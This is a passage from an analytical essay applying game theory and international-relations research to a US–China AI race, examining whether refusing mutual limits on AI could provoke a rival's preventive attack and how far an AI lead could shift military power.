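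The model assumes that both states know the size of the gap and agree on how bad losing control would be. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly take this danger seriously, which would make a moratorium more likely. Their evidence is mostly statements by researchers, polls of Americans, and safety institutes founded by the United States and its partners, which reveal little about what a rival government believes.

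"Holding back" in both models also restricts AI less than a lasting cap would. At RAND's baseline pace, one country still gets AGI first. In the moratorium model, a pause removes the danger of losing control but leaves the stronger state likely to win. A rival could accept either arrangement and still face a power shift later. The models may therefore make a weaker rival look less willing than it would be to accept a cap that kept anyone from winning, and make a slowdown look safer than it would be.

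*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) is more pessimistic. It begins with a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China in which cooperation produces the most economic growth, but both sides choose sabotage. Adding "wonder weapons", preemptive strikes or repeated choices makes the competition worse, although repetition helps cooperation in the RAND model. One possible reason for the difference is that a state with a breakthrough weapon need not fear later punishment. Cooperation becomes possible when Root adds existential risks that accumulate over time, such as misuse and loss of control. In all three studies, the prospect of harm to both sides can make restraint attractive.

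### Worried and unconvinced rivals

The RAND condition for an assurance game, *c* > (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*), can hold because *c* is large or because *A* − *B* is small, so rivals may accept limits for different reasons. A worried rival accepts them because it fears superintelligence or domination by the state that builds it, while an unconvinced rival accepts them because it expects little from the technology and so gives up little. Both might sign the same treaty, but they would react very differently if the leader refused to sign.

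Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, argues that if China were worried enough about superintelligence to sabotage American AI, it would probably also limit its own AI in exchange for an American slowdown. Delaney offers this as a reason to expect a negotiated settlement. It also means that a leader that rejects mutual limits may be refusing a deal with the rival most likely to attack. Time's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* predicts that neither Xi Jinping nor Vladimir Putin would "stand idly by" if an American monopoly on power were imminent.

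If a rival government thinks that the leader is spending a fortune on better chatbots, it has no reason to risk a preventive war, because it doesn't expect the leader to become too strong to attack later. Rendall and colleagues expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they have concrete evidence. This disbelief could make governments careless about AI safety, but it could also make preventive war less likely.

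The danger of an unneeded lead therefore comes mainly from worried rivals. Suppose a worried rival has a 20 percent chance of attacking and an unconvinced one has a 1 percent chance. If the leader thinks its rival is equally likely to be either, the overall risk is 10.5 percent, and 10 of those points come from the possibility that the rival is worried. Evidence that a rival would have accepted limits, even combined with a general argument about preventive war, does not show that an attack is likely, since the rival may have been willing to accept them because it did not care.

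Whether a rival would keep to a cap also depends on whether it fears superintelligence itself or only domination by the leader. Suppose that winning the race is worth 10 to the rival, domination by the leader is worth 0, and life under a cap is worth 5. If the rival has only a 20 percent chance of winning an open race, racing is worth 2, so it would accept a cap. But if secret cheating would raise its chance to 60 percent, cheating is worth 6. A rival that fears only domination would then sign the treaty and break it, unless inspectors had more than a one-in-four chance of catching it early enough to put it back in the open race. If cheating also carried an expected loss of more than 1 from losing control of its own AI, the rival would comply even without inspectors.

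A rival that fears loss of control may be harder to reassure, because a promise not to exploit the lead does not help if the leader can't control what it builds. Delaney points out that a takeover by an American AI would be no better for China than American domination. But such a rival can also reduce the danger by helping the leader. Rendall and colleagues note that no state wants its competitors to lose control of superintelligence, and that during the Cold War the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about locks that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. If the rival thinks the leader's AI can be made safe, it may prefer sharing safety research to attacking.

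### How an unconvinced rival could become worried

An unconvinced rival may change its mind. If it had a 30 percent chance of becoming worried while it could still act, the risk of attack in the example would rise from 1 percent to about 7 percent, and most of that risk would come from the possible change of mind.

The leader's own rhetoric could have this effect. The Trump administration has said it seeks "global AI dominance". Rendall and colleagues cite Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that people and organizations associated with the United States have constructed and promoted almost all of the story that China is racing to superintelligence. A Chinese official who doubts that AI will transform warfare may reconsider after repeatedly hearing American officials say it will decide who leads the world. Boasting alone might not be enough, since governments are used to it, but it would be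 more convincing alongside secret military projects or AI that visibly speeds up its own development. Delaney expects China to understand much better what advanced AI can do as the technology improves in the coming years.

If the leader persuades its rival that superintelligence threatens everyone, the rival has more reason to accept a treaty, but also more reason to attack if the talks fail. Warning of catastrophe while insisting on staying ahead is particularly risky. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in China's state-run Global Times, quotes Chinese experts who think that Americans on both sides of the slowdown debate want to contain China. A government that believed this could take the warnings seriously without trusting the people who give them. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes combining mutual restraint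 with assurance and resilience instead of threatening preventive war.

The most dangerous time for a rival to become worried is when it can still do damage but has little time left for talks. A rival that becomes worried earlier has time to negotiate, and one that becomes worried much later may no longer be able to attack effectively. Delaney describes how China could become worried that late if its experts kept doubting that today's language models could lead to superintelligence, worked on other designs and were then surprised by American success.

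### Racing instead of attacking

If the leader refuses a rival's offer of limits, the rival can also start racing. In every game that Abraham and colleagues analyze, a country wants to accelerate if it believes the other will. A refusal therefore leads to a race in their models, which leave out the option of attacking. Rendall and colleagues think that China may feel compelled to race if the idea of an AI race takes hold. According to Roussel and colleagues, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, announced a roadmap toward superintelligence with more than $53 billion in investments, but a company's plan does not show that the Chinese government has decided to race.

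Racing can make an attack unnecessary if it narrows the lead enough. In the simplified example from the previous section, the rival gets 4 from attacking and 2.8 from accepting a lead of 0.8. If it could hold the leader to 0.6 by racing, peace would be worth 4.6 minus the cost of the race, so it would prefer racing to attacking if the race cost less than 0.6. Delaney thinks that China might trust that it can stay close behind the United States, perhaps by stealing trained models, and so see no need for sabotage. This is less plausible if AI improves very quickly or China has too few chips to use what it steals. Export controls on chips may preserve the leader's advantage, but they could also take away the rival's main alternative to an attack.

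A rival that fears losing control of AI has less reason to race, since racing adds to that danger. A rival might also combine racing with sabotage, using the attacks to gain time to catch up. Delaney expects that the United States would probably escalate in response, but that a settlement would be easier if the rival offered to limit its own AI.

Racing by the rival also makes it harder to tell whether the lead was unneeded. In an assurance game, even a rival that would have accepted restraint races once it believes the leader will, so the leader may mistake this racing for proof that the rival would never have accepted limits. The rival's behavior before the leader's choice is therefore better evidence of whether it would have accepted restraint than its behavior afterwards.

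### Which kind of rival China resembles

Current evidence about China is mixed. Its foreign ministry responded to the September calls for a slowdown by criticizing "fear-mongering" (Xinhua, *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance*, 2026). The next day, it called for stronger safeguards to prevent AI from "getting out of control" (Xinhua, *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism*, 2026). The minister of state security has listed six main risks from AI, including threats to the political regime (Rao, *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*, 2026). China's ambassador in Washington has called for joint "guardrails and brakes" instead of an arms race (*China warns US against creating 'iron curtain' around AI*, 2026). These statements suggest a worried rival, or at least one with some worried officials.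 But Gao Wen, a member of China's national advisory committee on AI, said in December that "Development is paramount" (Faisal, *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*, 2026). Delaney notes that doubts about whether language models will lead to superintelligence seem more common among influential people in China than in the United States, which would fit an unconvinced rival. An analyst quoted in The News International's *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (2026) says that China is "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American companies. China might respond differently to equal limits, but its general support for brakes does not show that it would accept a cap. On balance, China's public position looks more like that of an unconvinced rival with growing security concerns than that of a government that already sees a closing window.

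## What each side can see and infer about the other

A rational leader would not choose to race ahead in AI if its rival could watch it build and would certainly attack to stop it, because racing would bring war and no lead. This is a difficulty for the argument that a lead can give a rival reasons for preventive attack. In *Known Unknowns* (2014), Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro concluded that an endogenous power shift, one that results from one side's decision to build, leads to war only if the other side can't be sure what the builder is doing.

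### Building in plain view

In Debs and Monteiro's model, one state decides whether to pay for new military power. Before that power is ready to use, its opponent looks for signs of a build-up and then either attacks or keeps the peace. If the opponent sees everything, there is no war. When the opponent would lose less by attacking than by letting the balance of power shift, its threat to attack is believable and the first state does not arm. When it would lose more by attacking, the first state arms and the opponent puts up with it.

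The earlier simplified example works the same way. Each side gets 5 if the leader doesn't build, and 4 from a war at the start, because each loses 1 by fighting. If the leader builds until its chance of winning is 0.8, and the two still split the present payoff equally, the leader gets 7.7 minus the cost of building, and the rival gets 2.3. A rival that sees the build-up therefore attacks, and a leader that expects this prefers to keep its 5. If each side lost 3 by fighting, the rival would get only 2 by attacking, so the leader could build openly.

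This result requires the leader to understand the rival as well as the rival understands the leader. A leader that mistakes a worried rival for an unconvinced one may build openly because it expects no response. The result also requires the leader's government to control its AI companies.

### Building in secret

Suppose the rival detects only some build-ups in time. If it attacks only with proof, the leader is tempted to build and hope to escape notice. If it always attacks, the leader gains nothing by building and saves the money, but then the rival has no reason to attack. Neither side can therefore settle on a predictable plan. In the model's solution, the leader builds some of the time, and the rival sometimes attacks without proof.

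Some preventive attacks hit a state that is not arming. Even a careful, unbiased rival can launch one, because a state that is not arming can look just like one that hides its work well. Debs and Monteiro apply this reasoning to the American invasion of Iraq in 2003.

Let *G* be what the shift would give the leader and take from the rival, *L* the rival's loss from attacking, *k* the cost of building, and *q* the chance that the rival detects a build-up in time. In a simple form that ignores the leader's own losses in a war, Debs and Monteiro's condition for war to be possible is

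*G* > *L* and (1 − *q*)*G* > *k*

The rival is willing to attack only if it would lose more from the shift than from a war. A secret build-up tempts the leader only if the gain *G*, multiplied by the chance of escaping detection (1 − *q*), exceeds the cost *k*. If the leader would also lose *L* in an attack, the temptation is weaker and this condition becomes (1 − *q*)*G* > *k* + *qL*. In the example, *G* is 2.7 and *L* is 1. If *k* is 0.5, the rival can prevent a build-up without a war as long as it would detect at least 60 percent of build-ups. If it would detect fewer, it attacks without proof once it thinks the chance of a hidden build-up is above *L*/*G*, or 37 percent.

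The table applies this reasoning to several versions of the example.

| Case | Leader builds | Rival attacks | Share of attacks that hit a leader that isn't building |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival detects 30% of build-ups | 46% | 73% | 51% |
| Rival detects 50% | 54% | 57% | 33% |
| Rival detects 70% | Never | Never | None |
| Detects 30%, larger shift (to 0.95) | 32% | 82% | 67% |
| Detects 30%, war costs each side 0.5 | 25% | 73% | 73% |
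| Detects 30%, war costs each side 3 | Always | Never | None |

These percentages are far too high to be forecasts, partly because the rival can only go to war or do nothing. The direction of the changes matters more. With better intelligence, the rival attacks less often and a smaller share of its attacks are mistaken. A larger shift in power has the opposite effect on both. When the rival would lose less by attacking, more of its attacks are mistaken, which Debs and Monteiro present as one of their main findings. If the rival will attack on little suspicion, the leader seldom risks building, so the attacks more often hit a leader that has built nothing. A form of sabotage that exposes the rival to little loss could therefore discourage an AI build-up while making mistaken attacks more common.

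Secrecy also hurts the leader. When the chance of detection is 30 percent, the leader gets about 4.3 on average and the rival gets 4, but each would get 5 if the rival could see everything. A leader that isn't seeking dominance therefore has a selfish reason to let its rival see what it is doing.

The United States is developing AI fairly openly, and China has not gone to war over it. In the model, this would mean that China doubts the shift in power will be large or thinks an attack would do China too much harm. Either judgment could change as AI improves. The rival also has to work out whether a particular project will shift power, and how soon, which is harder than finding out whether the leader is building AI.

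### What outsiders can see of an AI project

The physical parts of AI development are hard to hide. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says countries can probably see much of each other's projects while training the best models takes many thousands of advanced chips, but warns that this could change. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, point out that the hardware costs billions of dollars and fills data centers so large and hot that builders can't easily put them underground. Satellites can photograph these buildings, and analysts can estimate how much electricity they use.

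The analyst still won't know how well the owner uses the chips. Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, argues that algorithms, model architectures and ways of learning more from the same data may matter as much as chips, computing power and data centers. The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, after spending considerably less than American companies spent on their best models, and credited its algorithms for part of the saving. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said that R1 had surprised them. A rival would find it harder still to judge a model that a company kept for its own researchers than one like R1, which was public and which anyone could test.

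A rival can see what a country uses AI for even less easily than it can see the algorithms. The same data center can run a chatbot in the morning and search for flaws in a foreign network at night. Private ownership does not rule out government use, because governments buy from private companies. Patell and Guest cite awards from the US Defense Department to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, with a ceiling of $200 million.

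Rendall and colleagues think the two sides will probably disagree about the balance of power, because nobody can count AI the way they count missiles or planes, and tests of its abilities are imprecise. Secret cyberattacks could make this worse. A government might enter a crisis without knowing that its opponent had already broken into its networks, and both sides might expect to win.

The detection rate *q* could be low even if the rival can see every data center, because seeing the building doesn't reveal whether the project inside will shift power. AI also allows false alarms, which the simple model leaves out by assuming that signs of a build-up appear only if there is one. In Arnold's hypothetical example, China stockpiles advanced chips for a national cloud-computing service, but American analysts conclude that it is about to surge ahead, and Washington sabotages the harmless project.

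### Can states see enough for deterrence?

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The paper predicts that states "will act to disable threatening AI projects" instead of waiting for a rival to use superintelligence against them. To do this, a state has to know which projects are threatening while it can still stop them.

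Arnold doubts that the United States and China can observe each other's AI development well. Progress may come in spurts, and a company could make a breakthrough and use it before foreign intelligence services understand what has happened. China would have to watch at least a dozen American companies that develop advanced models, some at several sites. Spies who find out how far a project has come can also steal its methods, so the leader may treat monitoring as theft. A state might also spread false information to make its AI look weaker than it is.

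Arnold thinks China can see American AI progress more easily than the United States can see China's, because security at American companies is poor and China's government can watch its own people more closely. The United States learns something from the open models that Chinese companies publish, but these may not be the companies' best.

In Arnold's worst case, uncertainty itself becomes a reason to attack. Government A thinks that government B may believe A is close to superintelligence and may therefore be about to strike, so A considers striking first. B can reason the same way, and both might do so even if neither is close to superintelligence.

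Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility is a problem for AI races in general and isn't specific to MAIM. Even without MAIM, spies would watch foreign AI projects and military hackers would prepare to disrupt them. They also think visibility is better than Arnold suggests, because data centers are conspicuous and lax security leaves most companies' information open to well-resourced states. They expect that AI systems improving themselves without human help would take months or years to produce superintelligence, not days, which would give others time to notice. Each side could learn more through inspections and through talks about which activities would provoke sabotage.

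This is a fair defense of MAIM against the charge that it creates the danger. But Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would plausibly push states toward early or mistaken escalation, which supports the case against an unneeded lead. Their evidence on visibility is also likely to become outdated, because a leader has good reasons to improve its companies' security when criminals and terrorists might steal models too. In the example, a fall in detection from 70 to 30 percent turns a stable peace into a 73 percent chance of attack. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* explains that deterrence by sabotage would need security strong enough to keep models away from non-state groups but weak enough for other states to watch and disrupt the work. Inspections under a treaty could let the rival see what it needs to see without making models easier to steal.

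### How peaceful states frighten each other

Even a rival that knew everything about the leader's AI would not know what the leader meant to do with it. Political scientists call one version of this problem the security dilemma, which Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, describes as a situation in which many of the steps a state takes to protect itself make others less safe. Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but that navy could also seize German colonies and cut off German trade, whatever British ministers intended.

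Fear can also lead a state to overlook its safest choice. A 1903 British army memorandum on whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan, compared the outcomes if Britain built one, if Russia did, and if both did. It favored building, but Jervis notes that it never mentioned the possibility that neither would build. A debate about whether the United States or China will win the AI race can likewise leave out the possibility that neither will race.

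*War and Misperception* (Jervis, 1988) contrasts two accounts of how wars begin. In the spiral model, each side wrongly sees the other as a menace and protects itself with threats, which confirm the other's fears. In the deterrence model, an aggressive state attacks because it underestimates how hard its opponents will fight. Concessions could end a spiral, but they might encourage an aggressor that threats could have stopped. People who disagree about which model applies usually disagree about what the other state wants.

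Jervis thinks states overestimate hostility more often than they underestimate it. Peaceful governments tend to assume that others can see they are peaceful. Richard Perle, later a US assistant secretary of defense, argued that the United States should build up its arms if it was unsure about Soviet intentions. It would need the weapons if the Soviets were aggressive, and would only have wasted money if they weren't. Perle left out the possibility that the build-up would frighten a peaceful Soviet Union. In 1950, Secretary of State Dean Acheson said that American troops could advance toward China's border with Korea because the Chinese understood that the United States was no threat to them. China entered the war, and American leaders took this as proof of its hostility.

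An AI leader might wrongly refuse limits because it knows its own aims are defensive, and then make the same mistake again by treating the rival's preparations for sabotage as evidence that it was right to refuse. But rising hostility does not prove that either side misunderstood the other. Jervis gives the example of the United States and Japan, which threatened each other more and more throughout the 1930s. They were not simply mistaken about each other, since Japan would rather risk defeat than give up its domination of China, and the United States would rather fight than accept it. A rival that wanted to dominate its region with AI might have a similar conflict with the leader even if the leader had never raced.

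### Trust without naivety

Spirals can occur without biased judgment, though it makes them worse. *Game Theory and the Spiral Model* (1997), by the political scientist Andrew Kydd, analyzes an arms race in which each state is unsure whether the other is greedy or only wants security, and how much the other fears it. A greedy state builds because it wants to attack. A state that only wants security may also build if it is afraid, but it may hold back if it trusts the other side. A perfectly rational observer who sees a build-up will therefore think greed more likely, even though a frightened state could have done the same. Kydd finds that weak states, and those that would suffer most from racing and war, are the most likely to hold back to show that they mean no harm. A strong state in the lead may therefore refuse to hold back even if it is not greedy.

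Jervis's work suggests, however, that a state that could survive being cheated has less reason to act on the first sign of danger. A leader far enough ahead to recover from a broken agreement therefore can't easily claim that it refused to make one out of fear. In the debate over whether to build the hydrogen bomb, opponents of a crash program thought the American lead was large enough to be safe even if the Soviets got ahead for a time. Supporters thought that if the Soviets got the bomb first, "catastrophe becomes all but certain." A leader that thinks the same about superintelligence might be afraid even when it is far ahead.

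Kydd later defined trust as the belief that the other side would rather cooperate than exploit one's cooperation. Wheeler (2008) quotes and criticizes this definition, and finds merit in the objection that a purely self-interested actor can never pass up a chance to gain by exploiting others. Kydd treats trust as a probability and asks how high it must be before cooperation is worth the risk, so his approach does not require blind faith.

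Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, use a simple game to show how much trust cooperation requires. A peaceful player gets 2 if both players cooperate, 1 if it exploits a cooperative opponent, 0 if neither cooperates, and −1 if its opponent exploits it. If peaceful opponents cooperate and hostile ones don't, the player does better by cooperating when it is more than 50 percent confident that its opponent is peaceful. That threshold rises to 75 percent if being exploited gives the player −3 instead of −1, and to about 95 percent if it gives −20. A rival that thinks the leader's AI could threaten its survival may therefore refuse to cooperate even if it thinks the leader is probably peaceful.

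In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, Kydd (2000) shows that states can build trust through risky gestures if peaceful states are more willing than hostile ones to take risks to cooperate. The first step must matter enough that a hostile state would rather exploit it than cooperate, but not so much that a peaceful state is afraid to take it. In principle, this works however little trust there is at the start.

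Yoder and Haynes tested this prediction in a laboratory experiment. As predicted, players with peaceful incentives identified each other best when the first step had middling stakes. But they cooperated much less often than the theory predicts, and low initial trust made cooperation significantly harder. The players were not governments, and they couldn't talk or send inspectors. Still, the experiment gives some reason to doubt that two suspicious states would come to trust each other as reliably as Kydd's model implies.

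### What a refusal tells the rival

Suppose the rival thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the leader would exploit a lead, for example by dictating the rival's foreign policy, and a 70 percent chance that the leader is racing only out of fear, because it expects others to cheat. The rival proposes mutual limits, and the leader refuses.

The rival can work out how much to infer from a refusal by imagining 1,000 leaders in the same position, of whom 300 would exploit a lead and 700 are fearful. Suppose 90 percent of the exploiters, or 270, refuse. If half of the fearful leaders also refuse, there are 620 refusals in all, and the rival's estimate that it faces an exploiter rises from 30 to about 44 percent. If only 10 percent of the fearful leaders refuse, there are 340 refusals, and the estimate rises to about 79 percent.

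Whether this leads to an attack depends on the stakes. If the rival would lose 10 from being exploited and 4 from using force to prevent it, the rival attacks when it thinks the chance of exploitation is above 40 percent. It would wait at 30 percent, but either refusal would raise its estimate enough for it to attack.

The table shows how the result depends on what the rival believed before the refusal.

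| How often fearful leaders refuse | Initial suspicion 10% | Initial suspicion 30% | Initial suspicion 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 79% | 90% |
| 50% | 17% | 44% | 64% |
| 80% | 11% | 33% | 53% |

With an initial suspicion of 30 percent, the refusal pushes the rival over the threshold only if fewer than about 58 percent of fearful leaders would refuse. How many would refuse depends partly on the offer. Many fearful leaders would turn down a vague promise to slow down, because they couldn't tell whether the rival was keeping it. Fewer would turn down equal caps that took effect at the same time, with inspectors who could visit any large data center. Refusing a safer offer can therefore raise the rival's suspicion more, because fear is a less likely explanation for the refusal.

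A rival that is willing to accept restraint is especially likely to draw the darker conclusion about a leader's refusal. The rival knows that its offer was sincere, and if it thinks like the governments Jervis describes, it will assume that the leader knows this too. It will then see no honest reason for the leader to refuse, even though the leader may never have believed the offer.

If half of fearful leaders would accept a cap but only 10 percent of exploiters would, acceptance lowers the rival's estimate of the chance that the leader is an exploiter from 30 to about 8 percent. A working cap would reassure the rival even if it learned nothing about the leader's intentions.

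### Excuses for refusal and changes of intention

A rival may have good reason to discount a single refusal, which is weak evidence when almost any government in the leader's position would have refused. The rival may know that the leader's legislature rejects most treaties, that AI companies have lobbied against limits, or that an election is near. If 80 percent of fearful leaders would refuse for such reasons, the rival's estimate rises only from 30 to about 33 percent, and it does not act. The rival may also have evidence of the leader's aims from other disputes.

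But the leader's aims could change after it gained the power to exploit its lead. Jervis observed in 1978 that decision makers cannot bind even themselves: "Minds can be changed, new leaders can come to power." Patell and Guest add that a rival may expect the leader to become more aggressive as dominance comes within reach. Suppose the rival has excused the refusal and sees a 33 percent chance that the present leader would exploit its lead. If a leader that means no harm now has a 20 percent chance of changing its mind or being replaced by a harsher successor, the total chance rises to about 46 percent, which is above the threshold again.

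This reply makes the lead itself, more than the refusal, the rival's reason for concern. The same chance of a change would raise the original 30 percent to 44 percent before the leader had refused anything. A rival that thinks this way has reason to worry even if it sees no hostility in the refusal, because the refusal leaves the leader free to acquire power that someone else may later use.

An attack could also change the leader's intentions. A fearful leader might recover, rebuild and decide it could never be safe while the rival was strong. If this risk added 3 to the rival's loss from attacking a merely fearful leader, the threshold for attacking would rise from 40 to about 54 percent. The rival would then wait at 44 or 46 percent but still attack at 79 percent, so a refusal would be most dangerous when the rival could think of no innocent explanation for it.

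## Whether an AI lead would close the rival's window to act

A lead on AI tests is not enough to give a rival reason for preventive attack, because even a hostile leader is not very dangerous if its AI gives it little new power. The lead must shift power so far that the leader can't make up for it with concessions, and so fast that the two sides can't adjust. The shift must also last long enough that preventing it would justify the losses of an attack, and the rival must expect it while it can still act. The present American lead of several months does not meet these conditions. A future lead might, if AI could defeat nuclear deterrence or speed up its own development so much that imitators fell far behind.

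### How large the shift could be

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang distinguish two levels of military advantage. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could overpower its opponents with non-nuclear weapons but would still fear nuclear retaliation. It might have far better drones, or a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a country's critical infrastructure. A state with a "strategic monopoly" could also escape nuclear retaliation, which would give it a decisive strategic advantage. Its AI might locate hidden submarines or mobile missile launchers, or run a missile defense that stopped any missiles that survived a first strike.

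The case does not depend on any one of these weapons. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang see superintelligence as a way to speed up all later military innovation, so a state that had it alone might invent weapons nobody has thought of yet. They compare the possible mismatch to that between the conquistadors and the Aztecs. These are only possibilities, and a rival that saw such weapons coming could prepare for them.

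### Fearon's reply

Fearon's 1995 theory explains why a coming shift in power can rule out a bargain, but he doubts that AI would cause a large enough shift between nuclear powers to do so. He argues this in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), and intends the argument to cover superintelligence as well as AGI.

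Before nuclear weapons, a state generally had to defeat an enemy's army before it could destroy the enemy's cities. A nuclear-armed state can inflict unbearable losses even if its own army is defeated. North Korea has a tiny economy and 7 percent as many people as the United States, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. Fearon compares a conflict between conventional powers to a wrestling match, which depends on size, strength and skill, and a conflict between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more about the outcome may win even if it is weaker.

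To undo this, AI would have to let the leader either destroy all of the rival's nuclear weapons at once or stop nearly all of them from reaching their targets. For a disarming strike, the leader would have to find submarines, trucks, aircraft and hidden stores at about the same time, in thousands of steps that nobody can test under real conditions. If the rival has 100 weapons and the leader has a 99 percent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others, the leader's chance of destroying them all is only 37 percent. At 99.9 percent per weapon, the chance rises to 90 percent, which still leaves a one-in-ten risk of retaliation, and the leader could not be sure which per-weapon figure was right.

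A cyberattack might disable the rival's command system. Fearon expects the effect to be temporary, so the leader would have to follow it with a physical attack or overthrow the rival's government. The rival could also isolate its nuclear systems more thoroughly from outside networks and use random codes printed on paper.

Missile defense looks even harder. The rival could counter it with decoys and missiles that change course unpredictably. Even if the defense became nearly perfect, the rival could smuggle small nuclear devices into the leader's country, as traffickers smuggle drugs, or send them toward ports in underwater drones. If AI made submarines easy to find in the oceans, China could keep missile submarines in Lake Qinghai, where no foreign navy could hunt them.

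Fearon also suggests limits that would apply to any intelligence. AI can't predict which way an army will attack if its general decides by tossing a coin in private. It also can't reliably forecast a unique event, such as a war in a particular year, that depends on countless details it can't observe. Fearon allows one exception, which is AI that could control the minds of the people in charge of the weapons. He says he has no answer to that, but thinks nuclear deterrence might then be among the smaller problems.

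Fearon concludes that reaching AGI first need not bring a sudden leap in military advantage, and that fear of China getting there first does not justify extreme measures. If this is right, both the rival's reason to attack and the leader's reason to race are weaker. But if a leader believes that losing the race would be fatal, to be consistent it must accept that its rival also has reason to fear losing.

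### Where nuclear deterrence may not be enough

Nuclear weapons protect a state's survival better than its lesser interests. Fearon accepts that AI could help a state seize marginal territory even from a nuclear-armed opponent, and that a one-sided advantage in cyberwar could greatly strengthen conventional forces for a while. In the simplified example, suppose deterrence protects the existing division of 70 percent of the prize, and AI wins the leader the other 30 percent. If the two sides start with equal shares, the leader's share rises from 0.5 to 0.65. The rival gets 4.15 from peace and 4 from attacking, so it waits. But if the rival's losses from an attack that settled the dispute were 0.5 instead of 1, it would attack even though it did not fear conquest.

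Deterrence also protects some rivals better than others. Fearon's argument applies to states that have made their nuclear forces hard to destroy, which may take years. China has fewer nuclear weapons than the United States, and *The Manhattan Trap* notes that Chinese strategists emphasize "asymmetric strategic stability", which relies on both powers remaining vulnerable. China might therefore worry much earlier than the United States about AI that can find missile launchers. A rival without nuclear weapons or a nuclear-armed ally would not have this protection at all.

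Rendall and colleagues think that people may be unable to judge what superintelligence could do, much as gorillas could not work out how people might defeat them. They add that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable. This is a fair objection to treating Fearon's countermeasures as a guarantee, but Fearon does not have to show that a disarming strike is impossible. The rival in the earlier example attacks only if it puts the chance that the leader gains complete control above one in three, or above about 22 percent without concessions. Fearon's reasons seem strong enough to keep a well-armed rival's estimate below both thresholds, at least until it sees evidence that its weapons are becoming vulnerable.

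### How fast the shift could come

A sudden jump is more dangerous than the same shift in small steps. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman argue that a gradual lead is unlikely to become decisive, because other states would see the lead growing early enough to interfere, and the technology would probably spread across borders before the leader could get far enough ahead.

The case for a jump rests on AI that does AI research by itself. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang imagine 10,000 copies of a system that works at 100 times human speed. Even if they made overall progress only ten times faster, a decade of AI development would fit into a year.

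AI progress has sped up since 2024, but by much less than this. Epoch AI combines many tests into an index of capability. The best scores have risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. These models work through a problem at length before answering. Models without this ability improved by 6 points a year. Epoch describes the faster rise as linear, whereas progress in an explosion would keep accelerating. An explosion could still follow, since AI may only be starting to speed up its own development.

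A state also has to turn better AI into military power. Even a brilliant design for a drone swarm requires factories, training and, as Fearon points out, thousands of small decisions by people whose interests conflict. Karl Mueller, in another chapter of the same volume, assumes that armies and economies will need more than a few years to adopt AGI widely after it arrives. In cyberwar, however, a state can exploit a newly discovered flaw in a network almost at once. An AI lead could therefore change the balance in cyberwar within months while hardly affecting the balance of submarines and missiles. The rival might lose its chance to sabotage the leader's networks long before it lost its ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons.

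### How long the lead could last

In the simplified example, a lead of 0.8 gives the rival reason to attack only if it covers more than 5 of the 9 units of future value. If each period is a year, the lead has to last nearly eight years.

Epoch AI estimates that China usually lags by about seven months, which is far shorter than that. Ahmed links a possible increase in this delay partly to export controls and a crackdown on distillation. Companies also give away models that are not far behind the best. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. In *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026), Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations describes China's Kimi K3 as likely the best open-weight model. Its developer, Moonshot, published the full model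 less than two weeks after its release in July.

Imitation may be slower in the skills that matter most for war. Moonshot claimed that Kimi K3 was comparable to the best American models. But in a joint British and American cyber assessment, the model scored 32.2 percent, while the top American models averaged 76.2 percent (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*).

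Theft could narrow even that gap. Miles Brundage, who contributed to the same volume as Fearon, writes that leading companies are far from ready to stop skilled government hackers from stealing their work. Unless this changes, he expects other states to stay close behind, limited mainly by computing power. Even the Manhattan Project, the secret American program that built the first atomic bomb, leaked key information to the Soviet Union.

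A rival might choose to be a fast follower, letting another state do the pioneering work and then quickly copying it. Mueller suggests China might be content to let the United States reach AGI first because China expects to put the technology to better use. A preventive attack would then be counterproductive because it would interrupt the research China hoped to copy. Chinese leaders might also doubt that the US government could control an AGI built by a private company.

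The fast-follower argument is persuasive at today's pace, but less so if AI progress accelerates. A follower seven months behind now trails by about 8 points on Epoch's index. If research became ten times faster and the delay stayed the same, seven months would equal almost six years of progress at today's rate. A stolen model would also help less, because it would soon be out of date. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the first state to automate AI research might keep its advantage for years or indefinitely.

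A short lead could also have lasting effects. If the leader used seven months of superiority to disable the rival's chip factories or take disputed territory, the rival would not recover everything by catching up later. The rival therefore has to consider how long the leader's gains would last as well as how long the leader's AI would stay ahead.

### Whether belief is enough

A rival acts on the shift in power it expects, which may differ from the one that would occur. Mueller argues that governments' beliefs about AI matter more for deterrence than how fast AI actually advances. If Chinese leaders became convinced that American AI would soon be able to destroy their nuclear forces, they would have a motive to attack even if Fearon was right that it never could.

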